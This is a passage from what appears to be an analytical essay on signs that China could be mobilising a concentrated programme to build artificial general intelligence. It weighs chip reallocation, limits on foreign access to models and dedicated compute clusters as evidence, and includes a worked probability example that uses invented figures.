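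| Leadership | AI is one of several priority technologies | One official has a budget, a technical goal and a deadline |
| Published work | Papers and downloadable models continue | The best models and methods disappear, in China too |
| Official wording | "General AI" alongside robots and traffic control | A measurable target for human-level ability |

Moving chips would be the strongest of these signs because it is expensive and hurts the companies that lose them. They would delay products, cloud customers would complain, and listed companies might have to explain the loss to investors. Officials might also ration chips simply because export controls had made them scarcer, but then they would probably try to keep several companies supplied. Giving most of the chips to a single developer would be hard to explain as rationing.

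Limits on foreign access to Chinese models would be much weaker evidence, because a government worried about hackers would also impose them, and companies have started to keep some models private to make more money. Suppose, with invented figures, that such limits would appear 80% of the time with a concentrated programme and 50% of the time without one. Seeing them would then raise a 10% probability of such a programme to about 15%. If a transfer of rivals' chips to one developer would happen 40% of the time with a programme and 4% of the time without one, seeing it would raise the same 10% to about 53%.

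The clusters in the new five-year plan could provide an early test of whether China is mobilizing to build artificial general intelligence. A site with 100,000 chips that rents them to many companies would be a larger version of what China already does. If the site's only tenant sold nothing, industrial policy would be a poor explanation.
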